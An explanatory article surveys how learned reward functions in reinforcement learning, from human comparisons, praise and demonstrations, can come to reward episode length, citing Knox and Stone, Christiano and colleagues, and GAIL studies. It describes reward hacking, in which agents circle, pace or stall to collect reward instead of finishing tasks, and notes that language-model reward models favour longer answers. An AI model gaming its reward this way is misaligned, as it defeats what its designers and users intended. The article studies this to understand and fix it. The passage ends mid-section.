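# Do Learned Reward Functions Outside Language Models Also Reward Length and Other Superficial Features?

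## How a learned reward function can come to pay for duration

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. For simple tasks, engineers can write the reward by hand, for example by giving a point for every brick broken in a video game or subtracting a little for every second a robot spends in a maze. But nobody has a good formula for a clean backflip or a helpful answer. For tasks like these, researchers often fit a function to human judgements or examples, usually with a neural network, and train the program to maximize its output. This function is called a learned reward function, or reward model.

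Reward models for language models tend to score longer answers higher, and the language models trained on them learn to write more. Researchers also use this method to train game players, robots and image generators, and it is not obvious whether the same flaw appears there. For a robot, the equivalent of answer length is the number of steps in an attempt at a task. If the robot receives reward at every step, a long attempt can have a higher total reward than a short one for reasons unrelated to the task.

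### Agents, episodes and returns

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard account, in which the two interact in discrete steps. At each step, the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. When the interaction breaks into separate runs, such as plays of a game, each run is called an episode.

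The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Often the sum gives later rewards less weight:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. At 1 all rewards count equally, and at 0 only the next one counts. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

Small choices in the reward determine whether an agent has a reason to prolong an episode, shorten it, or neither. In one of the textbook's examples, a cart must keep a hinged pole from falling over. If the reward is +1 for every step the pole stays up, the return is the number of steps, so the agent does better by lasting longer. A robot in a maze usually gets −1 per step, which encourages it to escape quickly. In an exercise in the chapter, the robot instead gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with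 no discounting. It shows no improvement, probably because escaping after ten thousand steps earns the same return as escaping after ten.

All three tasks have variable-length episodes, meaning that an episode can end early, through success or failure, and the agent's own behaviour affects when.

### Learning the reward from people

People can provide the data for a reward function as ratings, comparisons or demonstrations. With ratings, a person scores each piece of behaviour and the function learns to predict the scores. With comparisons, the person watches two clips and picks the better one. With demonstrations, the person performs the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that performance scores well.

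In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of clips rather than give demonstrations or scores. People cannot demonstrate behaviour they cannot perform, such as steering a many-jointed robot with a very non-human body, and they found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the simulated robot tasks, but neither had a consistent advantage on Atari video games. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and raters needed three to five seconds to compare an average pair.

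Getting from "this clip is better" to a number for every step takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. Write R(A) for the learned reward summed over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The model then gives the probability that a person picks A:

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

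If the two totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it is about 73%, and if A is ahead by 3, it is about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward function until these probabilities match the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. They left discounting out of the sum, which treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. Most later work has kept the undiscounted sum, according to *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences without a reward model.

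### A constant that the comparisons cannot reveal

The formula depends only on the difference between R(A) and R(B). Adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises the total for a clip of k steps by kc. If both clips have k steps, the difference between their totals doesn't change and neither do the predictions, so the new reward function fits the comparisons exactly as well as the original.

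Over a full episode of T steps, a constant offset c in the per-step reward adds cT to the undiscounted return. In variable-length episodes, the agent has some control over T, so a positive offset favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

For example, an agent might be in a corridor, 10 steps from a goal. Each step towards the goal gives a reward of −1 and each step away gives −2, so the sensible policy is to walk straight there. If the fitted reward function adds 2.5 to the reward for every step, a step towards the goal gives 1.5 and a step away gives 0.5.

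| Behaviour | Steps | Return under the original reward | Return with 2.5 added to every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 10 | −10 | 15 |
| Pace to and fro | 1,000 | −1,500 | 1,000 |

The comparisons do not reveal the offset. A clip with two steps towards the goal totals −2 under the original reward, and a clip with one step towards it and one away totals −3. With the offset, the totals are 3 and 2. The gap is 1 in both cases, so both functions predict that a rater picks the first clip 73% of the time, and more pairs of this kind would not distinguish them.

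Stepping away from the goal and back again gives a total reward of −3 under the original reward function, and an offset of c adds 2c to that total. When c is above 1.5, the total becomes positive, so the agent gains reward each time it repeats the loop. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the best plan is to delay and reach the goal on the last step, for a return of 1,005, so the agent would succeed every time and would only look slow.

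Discounting reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With γ at 0.99, the offset reward gives about 14 for walking to the goal and about 100 for pacing. A fixed episode length removes the effect, because cT is then the same whatever the agent does. In theory, a task that never ends also removes it, because the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state and doesn't change their order.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that learning from comparisons, on the assumption that they reflect summed reward, cannot in general recover the right policies when episode lengths vary. Its example is a grid world, a board of squares where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches a goal. If the reward were +1 instead, every optimal policy would avoid the goal. In the paper's experiments on grid worlds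 whose episodes could end, the standard method performed catastrophically without a workaround, with both computer-generated and human preferences.

In pole-balancing, by contrast, subtracting 2 from each step's reward of +1 makes dropping the pole at once the agent's best option. A reward has a survival bias if it favours prolonging the episode whatever the task, and a termination bias if it favours ending it. Both biases also occur in imitation learning. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that rewards that are never negative can leave an agent looping instead of finishing.

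If the data do not fix the offset, it has to be set some other way. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, noting that the rewards' position was "underdetermined" by the learning problem. But the average depends on the behaviour it is taken over. Suppose three in four of the agent's steps in the corridor have so far been away from the goal. Its average reward is −1.75, and subtracting that leaves 0.75 for a step towards the goal and −0.25 for a step away. A loop of one step each way now earns 0.5, so the agent can gain reward by dawdling. If its steps had been split evenly between the two directions, the loop would earn nothing. Ratings could in principle fix the zero, if people used the scale that way.

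Something close to the corridor example has happened in a recommender system. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to lead users towards an item the platform wanted to promote, through a path of up to ten intermediate recommendations. The reward came from a user simulator, a model fitted to records of what people had chosen. They trained separate policies on three measures of path quality, using film and book data. Each time, the paths grew to nearly the maximum length within a few hundred updates and became almost identical for all users. On all three measures, each extra item increased the path reward on average.

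Hou and colleagues grant that the best paths may well be long, but they see a problem in the order in which the model learns. Early in training, the sampled paths differ more in length than in quality, so the model first learns not to stop and then settles on long, poor paths. Subtracting the average step reward, so that an extra item gains nothing on average, gave better final results and more reasonable lengths. The positive average was therefore only part of the problem, and the rest came from how policy-gradient training, which makes high-scoring samples more likely, optimized the reward.

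Engineers sometimes reward duration on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a project on robot locomotion, adds a positive constant at every step to discourage early endings. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) considers moving a reward for ventilator-free days from the end of an episode to every step, and notes that such a move typically makes an agent prefer longer episodes. Its reward avoids this by shrinking to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. Both rewards are hand-designed, which suggests that the effect has little to do with learning. But the offset is harder to notice in a learned reward, because nobody chose it.

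### What the algorithm assumes after the last step

A positive offset favours long episodes only because the agent earns less after the episode ends. By convention, an episode that ends passes into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. This lets one formula for the return cover both tasks that end and tasks that do not. The convention is harmless with a hand-written reward, because the designer knows where zero is, but a learned reward may have its zero anywhere. If the offset of 2.5 also applied to every step after the goal, the agent in the corridor would have no reason to delay reaching it.

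How an algorithm treats the end of an episode can therefore also lead an agent to seek longer episodes. The same learned rewards can produce different behaviour depending on what the algorithm assumes about rewards after the end. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that many imitation algorithms implicitly assign zero reward to the absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends. Its method represents that state explicitly and learns a reward for it too.

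A similar repair is possible for comparisons. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, let clips extend past the end of the episode, with zero reward for the extra steps. In the corridor, a clip with the final step to the goal and one extra step totals −1 under the original reward, while a clip of two steps towards the goal totals −2. With the offset, the totals are 1.5 and 3. The predicted chance that a rater picks the finishing clip is 73% under the original function and 18% under the offset function, so the raters' choices can now be used to distinguish the two.

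The repair is incomplete because of how people judge clips. Knox and colleagues think raters respond less to the reward summed over a clip than to regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. Shown two clips with equal totals, one heading for the goal and one wandering off, most people would pick the first, but the summed-reward model predicts they would choose each equally often. If people do judge by regret, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in any state and negative for the rest, so if the fit were exact, no loop would total more than zero. Errors in the fit can push some loop's total above zero, and then the best policy under the fitted function never finishes. If every loop totals less than zero, the best policy always finishes, even in tasks where it should carry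 on.

The paper tested this with 1,080 training runs in 90 small grid worlds, using computer-generated preferences. It compared an agent that used the fitted function as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the total reward around the highest-reward loop correctly predicted which would do better. Adding the steps after the end moved the best action's score closer to zero, but not to zero, and the paper warns that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending still often arises. These are toy worlds, but the mechanism does not obviously depend on their size.

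Time limits raise a related problem. When a time limit cuts an episode short, the algorithm can treat the cutoff as a true ending, with no further reward, or it can add its own estimate of the reward that would have followed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared the two approaches in a grid world with two goals. Only the agent that added the estimate learned to always go for the more valuable goal, which is the right policy when time is unlimited.

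Many researchers avoid this problem by fixing the length of episodes. Christiano and colleagues gave a simulated robot a penalty for falling over instead of ending the episode, and in the Atari games they stopped telling the agent when a life or a game was over. They made these changes because an ending gives away information about the task even when the reward is hidden. The documentation of imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, goes further, stating that in standard test tasks such as pole-balancing, an algorithm needs to learn only the sign of the reward. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train its reward-learning algorithms on episodes of varying length.

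Shifting every reward by a large constant can worsen an agent's results by making learning harder, even if the agent has not become length-seeking. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward in simulated robot tasks set up to run indefinitely. In theory that should change little or nothing, but almost every combination of task and algorithm failed badly, even when the evaluation removed the added 100. Subtracting 100 from every reward had a similar effect.

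### When length goes with quality in the data

The last way a learned reward function can come to reward duration is through its training examples. In pole-balancing, longer attempts are better because the task is to keep the pole up. In other tasks, duration and quality may only happen to be correlated. Skilled players tend to survive longer, for example, and good demonstrations may get further into a task than bad ones. A network fitted to such data can predict the labels from elapsed time, or from anything that changes with it. Duration is then a superficial feature, because it accompanies good behaviour in the data without making it good. Cutting all clips to the same length hides their duration, but the clips may still show how late in an episode they occur. Subtracting a constant from the score does not help either, because the score itself now rises with time.

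This kind of association is not always harmful. With 1,400 computer-generated comparisons, the robots that Christiano and colleagues trained did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned function made the task easier to learn by giving positive rewards to whatever typically comes before high reward. The association becomes harmful when an agent finds a way to produce the accompanying feature alone.

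This is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores high on the reward used in training but low on what the designers wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A pair of reward functions is hackable if the two functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If every possible policy counts, including those that choose actions at random, practically any imperfect substitute for the true reward is hackable.

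Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, objected that the standard is too restrictive to be useful, and proposed one that starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A substitute reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that arise under the base policy. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated in normal traffic. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this version and describes it as the less strict of the two.

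The newer definition suits a reward that has picked up duration from its data, because the correlation is real among the skilled players and breaks once an agent learns to stall. It suits the corridor less well, because the correlation there depends on which steps are counted. Over the steps before the goal, the original and offset rewards correlate perfectly, since adding a constant does not change a correlation. If the zero-reward steps after the goal are counted too, the correlation becomes −1 for a base policy that walks straight to the goal, because the original reward is lower on the way there than afterward, while the offset reward is higher. The pacing agent's true return is −1,500 in both cases, but whether it has hacked a reasonable proxy or trained on a plainly wrong reward depends on whether we count those later steps, which no agent actually takes.

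## Human trainers' praise and agents that circle instead of finishing

Ratings give a learned reward a zero point, which comparisons leave undetermined. If a trainer presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad, zero lies between them, and a learning algorithm can use that zero as it stands. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) showed that this can fail. Their agents learned to predict a trainer's praise and planned ahead to collect as much of it as possible, and many of them went round in circles and never reached the goal. Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), which reports six experiments, is the fullest account of this work.

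### From key presses to a reward function

The experiments use TAMER, a framework that the same two researchers introduced in 2009. A person watches the agent act and presses keys to reward or punish it. Each press counts as +1 or −1, and several quick presses send a stronger signal. Because people react late, TAMER divides the value of each press among the agent's last few actions, based on how long people usually take to react. It then fits a function that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state.

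A TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. VI-TAMER uses the same predictions to plan ahead while the trainer is still giving feedback. It runs value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the rewards available there and the values of the states that can follow. In a grid of 30 squares, it could update every square about 40 times per step. The agent therefore behaved almost optimally for whatever reward function it had learned so far, so Knox and Stone could attribute failures to the objective rather than to poor planning.

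Earlier researchers had mostly avoided this kind of planning, apparently without noticing the pattern. Engineers who write a reward by hand rarely set γ below 0.9, but five of the six earlier projects that Knox and Stone reviewed used values between 0.7 and 0.9 for human reward. The sixth used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted about 13% as much as an immediate one.

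### People praise more than they punish

Knox and Stone thought the explanation might be that human reward is mostly positive. In a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal, people trained an agent to complete a task, and 69.8% of the rewards they gave were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards.

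The pattern was stronger in two of Knox and Stone's earlier experiments, one in which 27 people taught agents to play Tetris and another in which 19 taught an agent to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment.

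Why people do this is unclear, but *Reinforcement learning with human teachers* (2006), by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, suggests that they may be using praise to motivate the learner. It also found that people use rewards to guide the robot's next action as well as to judge its last one. Neither habit fits an algorithm that treats each reward only as a judgment of the last action.

### Why praise can stop an agent from finishing

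Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for every step towards a goal and nothing for any other step. An agent next to the goal can repeatedly step back and return, like the agent pacing in the corridor, and earn 1 for each return. Finishing earns 1 only once because it ends the episode. Without discounting, the loop eventually earns more than any finite reward for finishing.

Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit. In their example, a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, so circling forever has a discounted return of about 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50. If the loop passes next to the goal, the trainer would need to reward the final step with roughly 50 key presses to make finishing the better choice. The trainer's rewards have the same effect here as a positive per-step offset.

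Hand-written rewards had caused the same problem before. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they added a reward for progress towards the goal, a technique known as reward shaping. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward again and again.

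In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Without discounting, these additions sum to zero around any loop, because the agent returns to the potential it started from. Wiewiora writes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the method guarantees the learner will learn optimal behaviour. A person pressing keys has no such formula. To avoid positive circuits, they would have to take back at least as much reward when the agent moves away from the goal as they gave when it approached, which Knox and Stone think may be very unnatural for a trainer.

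The remaining choices are up to the agent's designer. One is to discount heavily, so that the agent gives little weight to rewards from later laps of a loop. Another is to make the task continuing, so that it never ends as far as the agent can tell. When the agent reaches the goal, it is returned to the start and can keep earning rewards. The table shows what each option is worth to an agent standing next to the goal if the trainer praises every step towards the goal and ignores the rest.

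| Discount factor | Finish, and the episode ends | Step back and forth forever | Finish, return to the start and keep finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

If the episode ends at the goal, finishing earns more than pacing back and forth only when γ is below about 0.62. In the continuing version, finishing earns more at every γ below 1. But that result depends on the trainer giving less praise for steps away from the goal than for steps toward it. If the trainer praised both equally, pacing would earn as much as finishing.

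A trainer could also break the loops by giving only negative rewards. Knox and Stone rejected this as a general rule because some tasks can end in failure, and an agent that receives only punishment may then do best by failing quickly.

### Nineteen trainers' rewards in mountain car

The first test reused the reward models from the 19 people who had trained the simulated car. In this standard task, called mountain car, the car has to accelerate back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone froze the reward models, so the agents got no new feedback while they learned. The researchers trained agents on each model at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent made 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps, and the researchers measured performance over the last 500 attempts.

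All 19 reward models led to the worst possible result, an average of 400 steps per attempt, when γ was 1, and 18 of them did when γ was 0.99. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out. Many of the agents did well for a while before their performance quickly collapsed, so someone who stopped training early could have concluded that the reward model worked.

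For every trainer, the agent collected more predicted reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents were succeeding at the objective they had been given, so this is a fairly clear case of reward hacking. However, the trainers had originally taught agents that looked only one step ahead, so they never saw the circling and could not respond to it.

### Live trainers in a grid world

In the next experiment, the trainers could respond. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, taught a simulated robot called Kermitbot to find water "as fast as possible". The robot moved through a 30-square grid with walls, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Knox and Stone randomly assigned the trainers to VI-TAMER agents with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after the robot reached the water five times or took 300 steps. The analysis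 covered 42 people, with 7 to 10 at each setting.

The share of robots that reached the water five times fell steadily as γ rose. It was significantly lower at 0.9 than at 0, and much lower at 1. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

Trainers adapted their feedback to γ. At γ = 0, all of them gave more praise than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But adapting was often not enough to prevent positive circuits. Of the 42 reward models, 35 still contained at least one, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished. The other seven models came from trainers who all gave less than 0.63 units of praise per unit of punishment.

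At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment from their trainers than any robot that reached it. The positive-circuit explanation predicts this result, which would be surprising if praise only indicated that the robot was doing well.

### Making the goal a way back to the start

Knox and Stone then repeated the grid experiment with a continuing task, using data from 107 trainers. They first reported this experiment in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), where they describe the goal as a gateway to more reward. In the original version, reaching the goal had cut the agent off from a world of mostly positive reward.

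The change worked well in this small grid. Success rates were similar at every discount factor below 1, and the highest rate of full success came at 0.99. More praise no longer went with failure, and at discount factors of 0.9 or less, agents whose trainers had praised more tended to be more successful.

Even if heavy discounting works about as well, it makes more work for the trainer. An agent with γ at 0 can learn only which action its trainer likes in each state. It can't use the information that the water is the goal, so the trainer has to teach every step. An agent that looks further ahead can find its own way to a state that earned a lot of praise.

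Two further tests suggest that giving up foresight to avoid circling leaves agents less able to adapt. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned to reach the water five times and started them from each of ten squares off the usual route. Of the 19 such agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten squares, and agents trained with lower discount factors did less well. The researchers then blocked the usual route two squares from the water. Nine of the 19 agents found another way, compared with one of the 14 trained at 0.9 and none of those trained with lower values. Agents with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the grid during training, so planning might not explain the whole gap.

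### Praise still does harm when the agent explores too little

The continuing version worked partly because VI-TAMER could update every state, which is impossible in a large task. Most reinforcement learning algorithms focus much more on states near the agent, which Knox and Stone call local bias. To study this bias, they built aVI-TAMER, a variant that plans by simulating sequences of up to 40 steps from the agent's current position.

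With γ at 0.99 in the continuing grid, the variant's median agent took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. The continuing task had no clear overall advantage over the version with endings, although agents that had found the shortest route seemed less likely to lose it.

Knox and Stone suspect that the agent circles because every state starts with an estimated value of zero. Once the agent has received praise in some states, it values them above the states it hasn't visited, so it returns to them for more. It would have to reach the goal to learn how much praise is available there, but its current estimates keep it from going. Adding a constant to every reward cannot change the best policy in a continuing task, but it can still mislead an agent that is learning and has accurate values only for nearby states.

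Wiewiora proved that, for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based shaping rewards has the same effect as adding the potentials to the starting values. If every state has the same potential K, the shaping reward is −(1 − γ)K per step. So when γ is 0.99, raising every starting value by 50 is equivalent to subtracting 0.5 from every reward, which would cancel out an average praise of 0.5. This suggests that higher starting values might work better, although the proof does not directly cover an agent whose reward function changes as the trainer presses keys.

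High starting values also make an agent explore widely, and in their 2013 paper Knox and Stone ruled them out for complex tasks partly because the agent would seem to the trainer to be ignoring feedback. By 2014 they thought a milder version might work, in which the reward model starts from an estimate of the average reward, but they left this for future work.

The same weakness appeared in a continuing version of mountain car, tested again with the 19 frozen reward models and a learning algorithm with local bias. At γ = 0.99, agents finished about 153 steps sooner on average than in the version with endings. But results were still especially poor when γ was above 0.9, and the best average result came at γ = 0.7.

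The last experiment added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the water was. Falling in ended the episode in the version with endings and sent the robot back to the start in the continuing version. All the agents used γ = 0.99. VI-TAMER in the continuing version again did best and was far more likely to reach the water ten times than VI-TAMER in the version with endings.

When episodes could end, though, aVI-TAMER was more likely than VI-TAMER to reach the water ten times, even though it was worse at maximizing reward. Knox and Stone think this was because aVI-TAMER was less likely to find the positive circuits. If they are right, a better planner can make a badly chosen objective more harmful, and a reward model that seems safe with one algorithm may fail with a stronger one.

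They advised using heavy discounting in current applications, where local bias is hard to avoid, and treating long-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a direction for research.

### Praise as a comment on behaviour

All of this assumes that it makes sense to add up a trainer's praise. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people give feedback as if the learner will maximize the total. In the study, 39 people trained virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of a garden. After each move, the trainer chose a response on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats).

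One six-step loop followed the path and then cut back through the garden to its start. The responses to its steps summed to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave the loop a positive total. That average is 0.2 per step, or about 20 for circling forever at γ = 0.99. No single response could exceed 1, so the reward for entering the house could not outweigh that total. The experiment had no reward model, so the positive loops came from people's responses and not from errors in fitting a model.

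The responses fell mainly into two groups of 17 people. One group rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded the dog whenever it was on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. Making the task continuing would not obviously help with the second group, because the dog could earn as much by pacing along the path as by finishing. Only one person's feedback looked designed for a learner that maximizes total reward.

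In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog improved, but 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total on the last day. Ho and colleagues concluded that people use praise to signal that an action was correct. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already proposed algorithms that treat feedback as communication whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy.

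MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argued in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that praise depends on how the learner has been behaving. Their trainers watched a virtual dog complete a task twice, either badly, passably or well. On the third attempt, every dog took the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the trainers' average response to the dog's first step was +9.8 if it had previously done badly, −18.3 if it had done passably and −10.8 if it had done well. No fixed function of state and action can reproduce this pattern. A reward model that keeps early praise may still reward a mediocre step long after the trainer has started to expect better.

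Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour. It makes praised actions more likely and punished ones less likely. It doesn't add up predicted future praise, so the agent has no such total to increase by circling. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one case, a single reward for staying still made the robot start moving, because that reward was weaker than the earlier ones and lowered the predicted reward for staying below the one for driving forward.

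The robot's trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to phase out praise as the robot improved. COACH still depends on the trainer reducing praise in a similar way. If a trainer kept praising every step of a loop, COACH would reinforce those steps too.

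## Imitation learning: rewards whose sign decides how long episodes last

Knox and Stone's agents went in circles because their trainers gave more praise than punishment. In imitation learning, the agent learns from demonstrations instead of a trainer's feedback, and the sign of the reward usually comes from a formula that an engineer picked. With the same demonstrations, one common formula can produce an agent that never finishes its task, and another can produce one that ends its episodes as soon as it can.

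### Turning a classifier into a reward

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. Small mistakes take the agent into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, and the errors build up. Adversarial imitation learning often works better with few demonstrations, because the agent also practises in the environment. The best-known adversarial method is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016.

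GAIL trains two networks, the agent's policy and a discriminator. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert rather than the agent. (Some papers, including the original, use D for the opposite probability.) The agent acts, the discriminator trains on steps from both the expert and the agent, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its steps get higher values of D. If training succeeds, the agent visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the expert does. The discriminator's best output is then 0.5 every time.

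Researchers have converted D into a reward in several ways. The original GAIL reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Another common choice is log D, which is never positive. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), a 2017 variant by Fu, Luo and Levine, uses their sum, log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. The table gives the values with natural logarithms.

| D | Positive reward, −log(1 − D) | Negative reward, log D | Neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D) |
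|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D, so they rank steps in the same order by how much they look like the expert's, but they differ in whether they make taking another step better than stopping. An agent that imitates perfectly gets 0.69 per step from the positive reward, for a discounted total of about 69 if the episode never ends and γ is 0.99. Under the negative reward, it loses the same amount. This resembles the per-step offset in the corridor, except that here the offset is present before training starts.

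*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) explains that maximizing each of these rewards amounts to minimizing a particular measure of the distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's. But that equivalence assumes that all episodes have the same length, so it doesn't cover cases where episode length varies.

### How looping can beat the expert

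Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that has three states: a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the midpoint and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from the start to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator's output for a move, D, is the share of the expert's steps spent on that move, divided by the sum of the expert's share and the agent's.

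| Move | Share of expert's steps | Share of looping agent's steps | D | Positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to midpoint | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Midpoint to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With γ at 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78. The looping route has a return of about 2.44, because it collects the reward for the first move twice and discounting reduces the total very little. The paper gives the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms. That shrinks both returns by the same factor, so looping still has the higher return.

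Training the discriminator for longer would not solve this. The move from the start to the midpoint makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping agent's, however many laps the agent does, so D stays at 0.5 for that move. Finishing at once would become the better choice only if the reward for the final move were about 50 times the reward for the first. That reward would be about 34.5, which requires D to be within about one part in 10¹⁵ of certainty.

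A lower discount factor would help. With the rewards in the table, the expert's route has the higher return when γ is below about 0.73. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, by Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, considers a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and zero for any other. It shows that looping is then at least as good as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means γ is at least about 0.618. The praised agent next to its goal has the same threshold, because the sums are the same. But heavy discounting has a drawback here too. Orsini and colleagues found that γ was one of the most important settings, and that values between 0.97 and 0.99 worked well on every task.

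A reward that is always negative encourages the agent to end the episode sooner. That helps if the episode ends only when the agent succeeds, but if failure also ends it, the agent may get the highest total reward by failing quickly.

### Agents that needed no demonstrations

To see how much the reward formula contributes by itself, Kostrikov and colleagues tried an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every step. The agent therefore received a constant positive reward and no information about the expert. The task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward and the episode ends if it gets into a bad pose.

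The agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning. In the standard version of Hopper, the robot gets a bonus of 1 for every step it stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that stayed upright and went nowhere would therefore score about 1,000.

The same formula failed on two tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm had to reach a given block in as few steps as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations by steering the arm in virtual reality. Even with 600 demonstrations, the agent with the positive reward completely failed to learn to imitate the demonstrators. The same group's method, which also learns a reward for what happens after the episode, learned to do so quickly.

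The positive reward did fairly well on Hopper without any demonstrations but failed on the arm with hundreds of them. Much of this bias comes from the reward formula, not from what the discriminator has learned.

Jena and colleagues tested rewards of both signs in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode could end early only if the agent reached the goal. In the other three, the agent could also end the episode early by failing. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed. In DistShift, touching lava ended the episode.

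The demonstrations were 1,000 runs by a trained agent, each about 10 steps long. The table gives the imitating agents' success rates.

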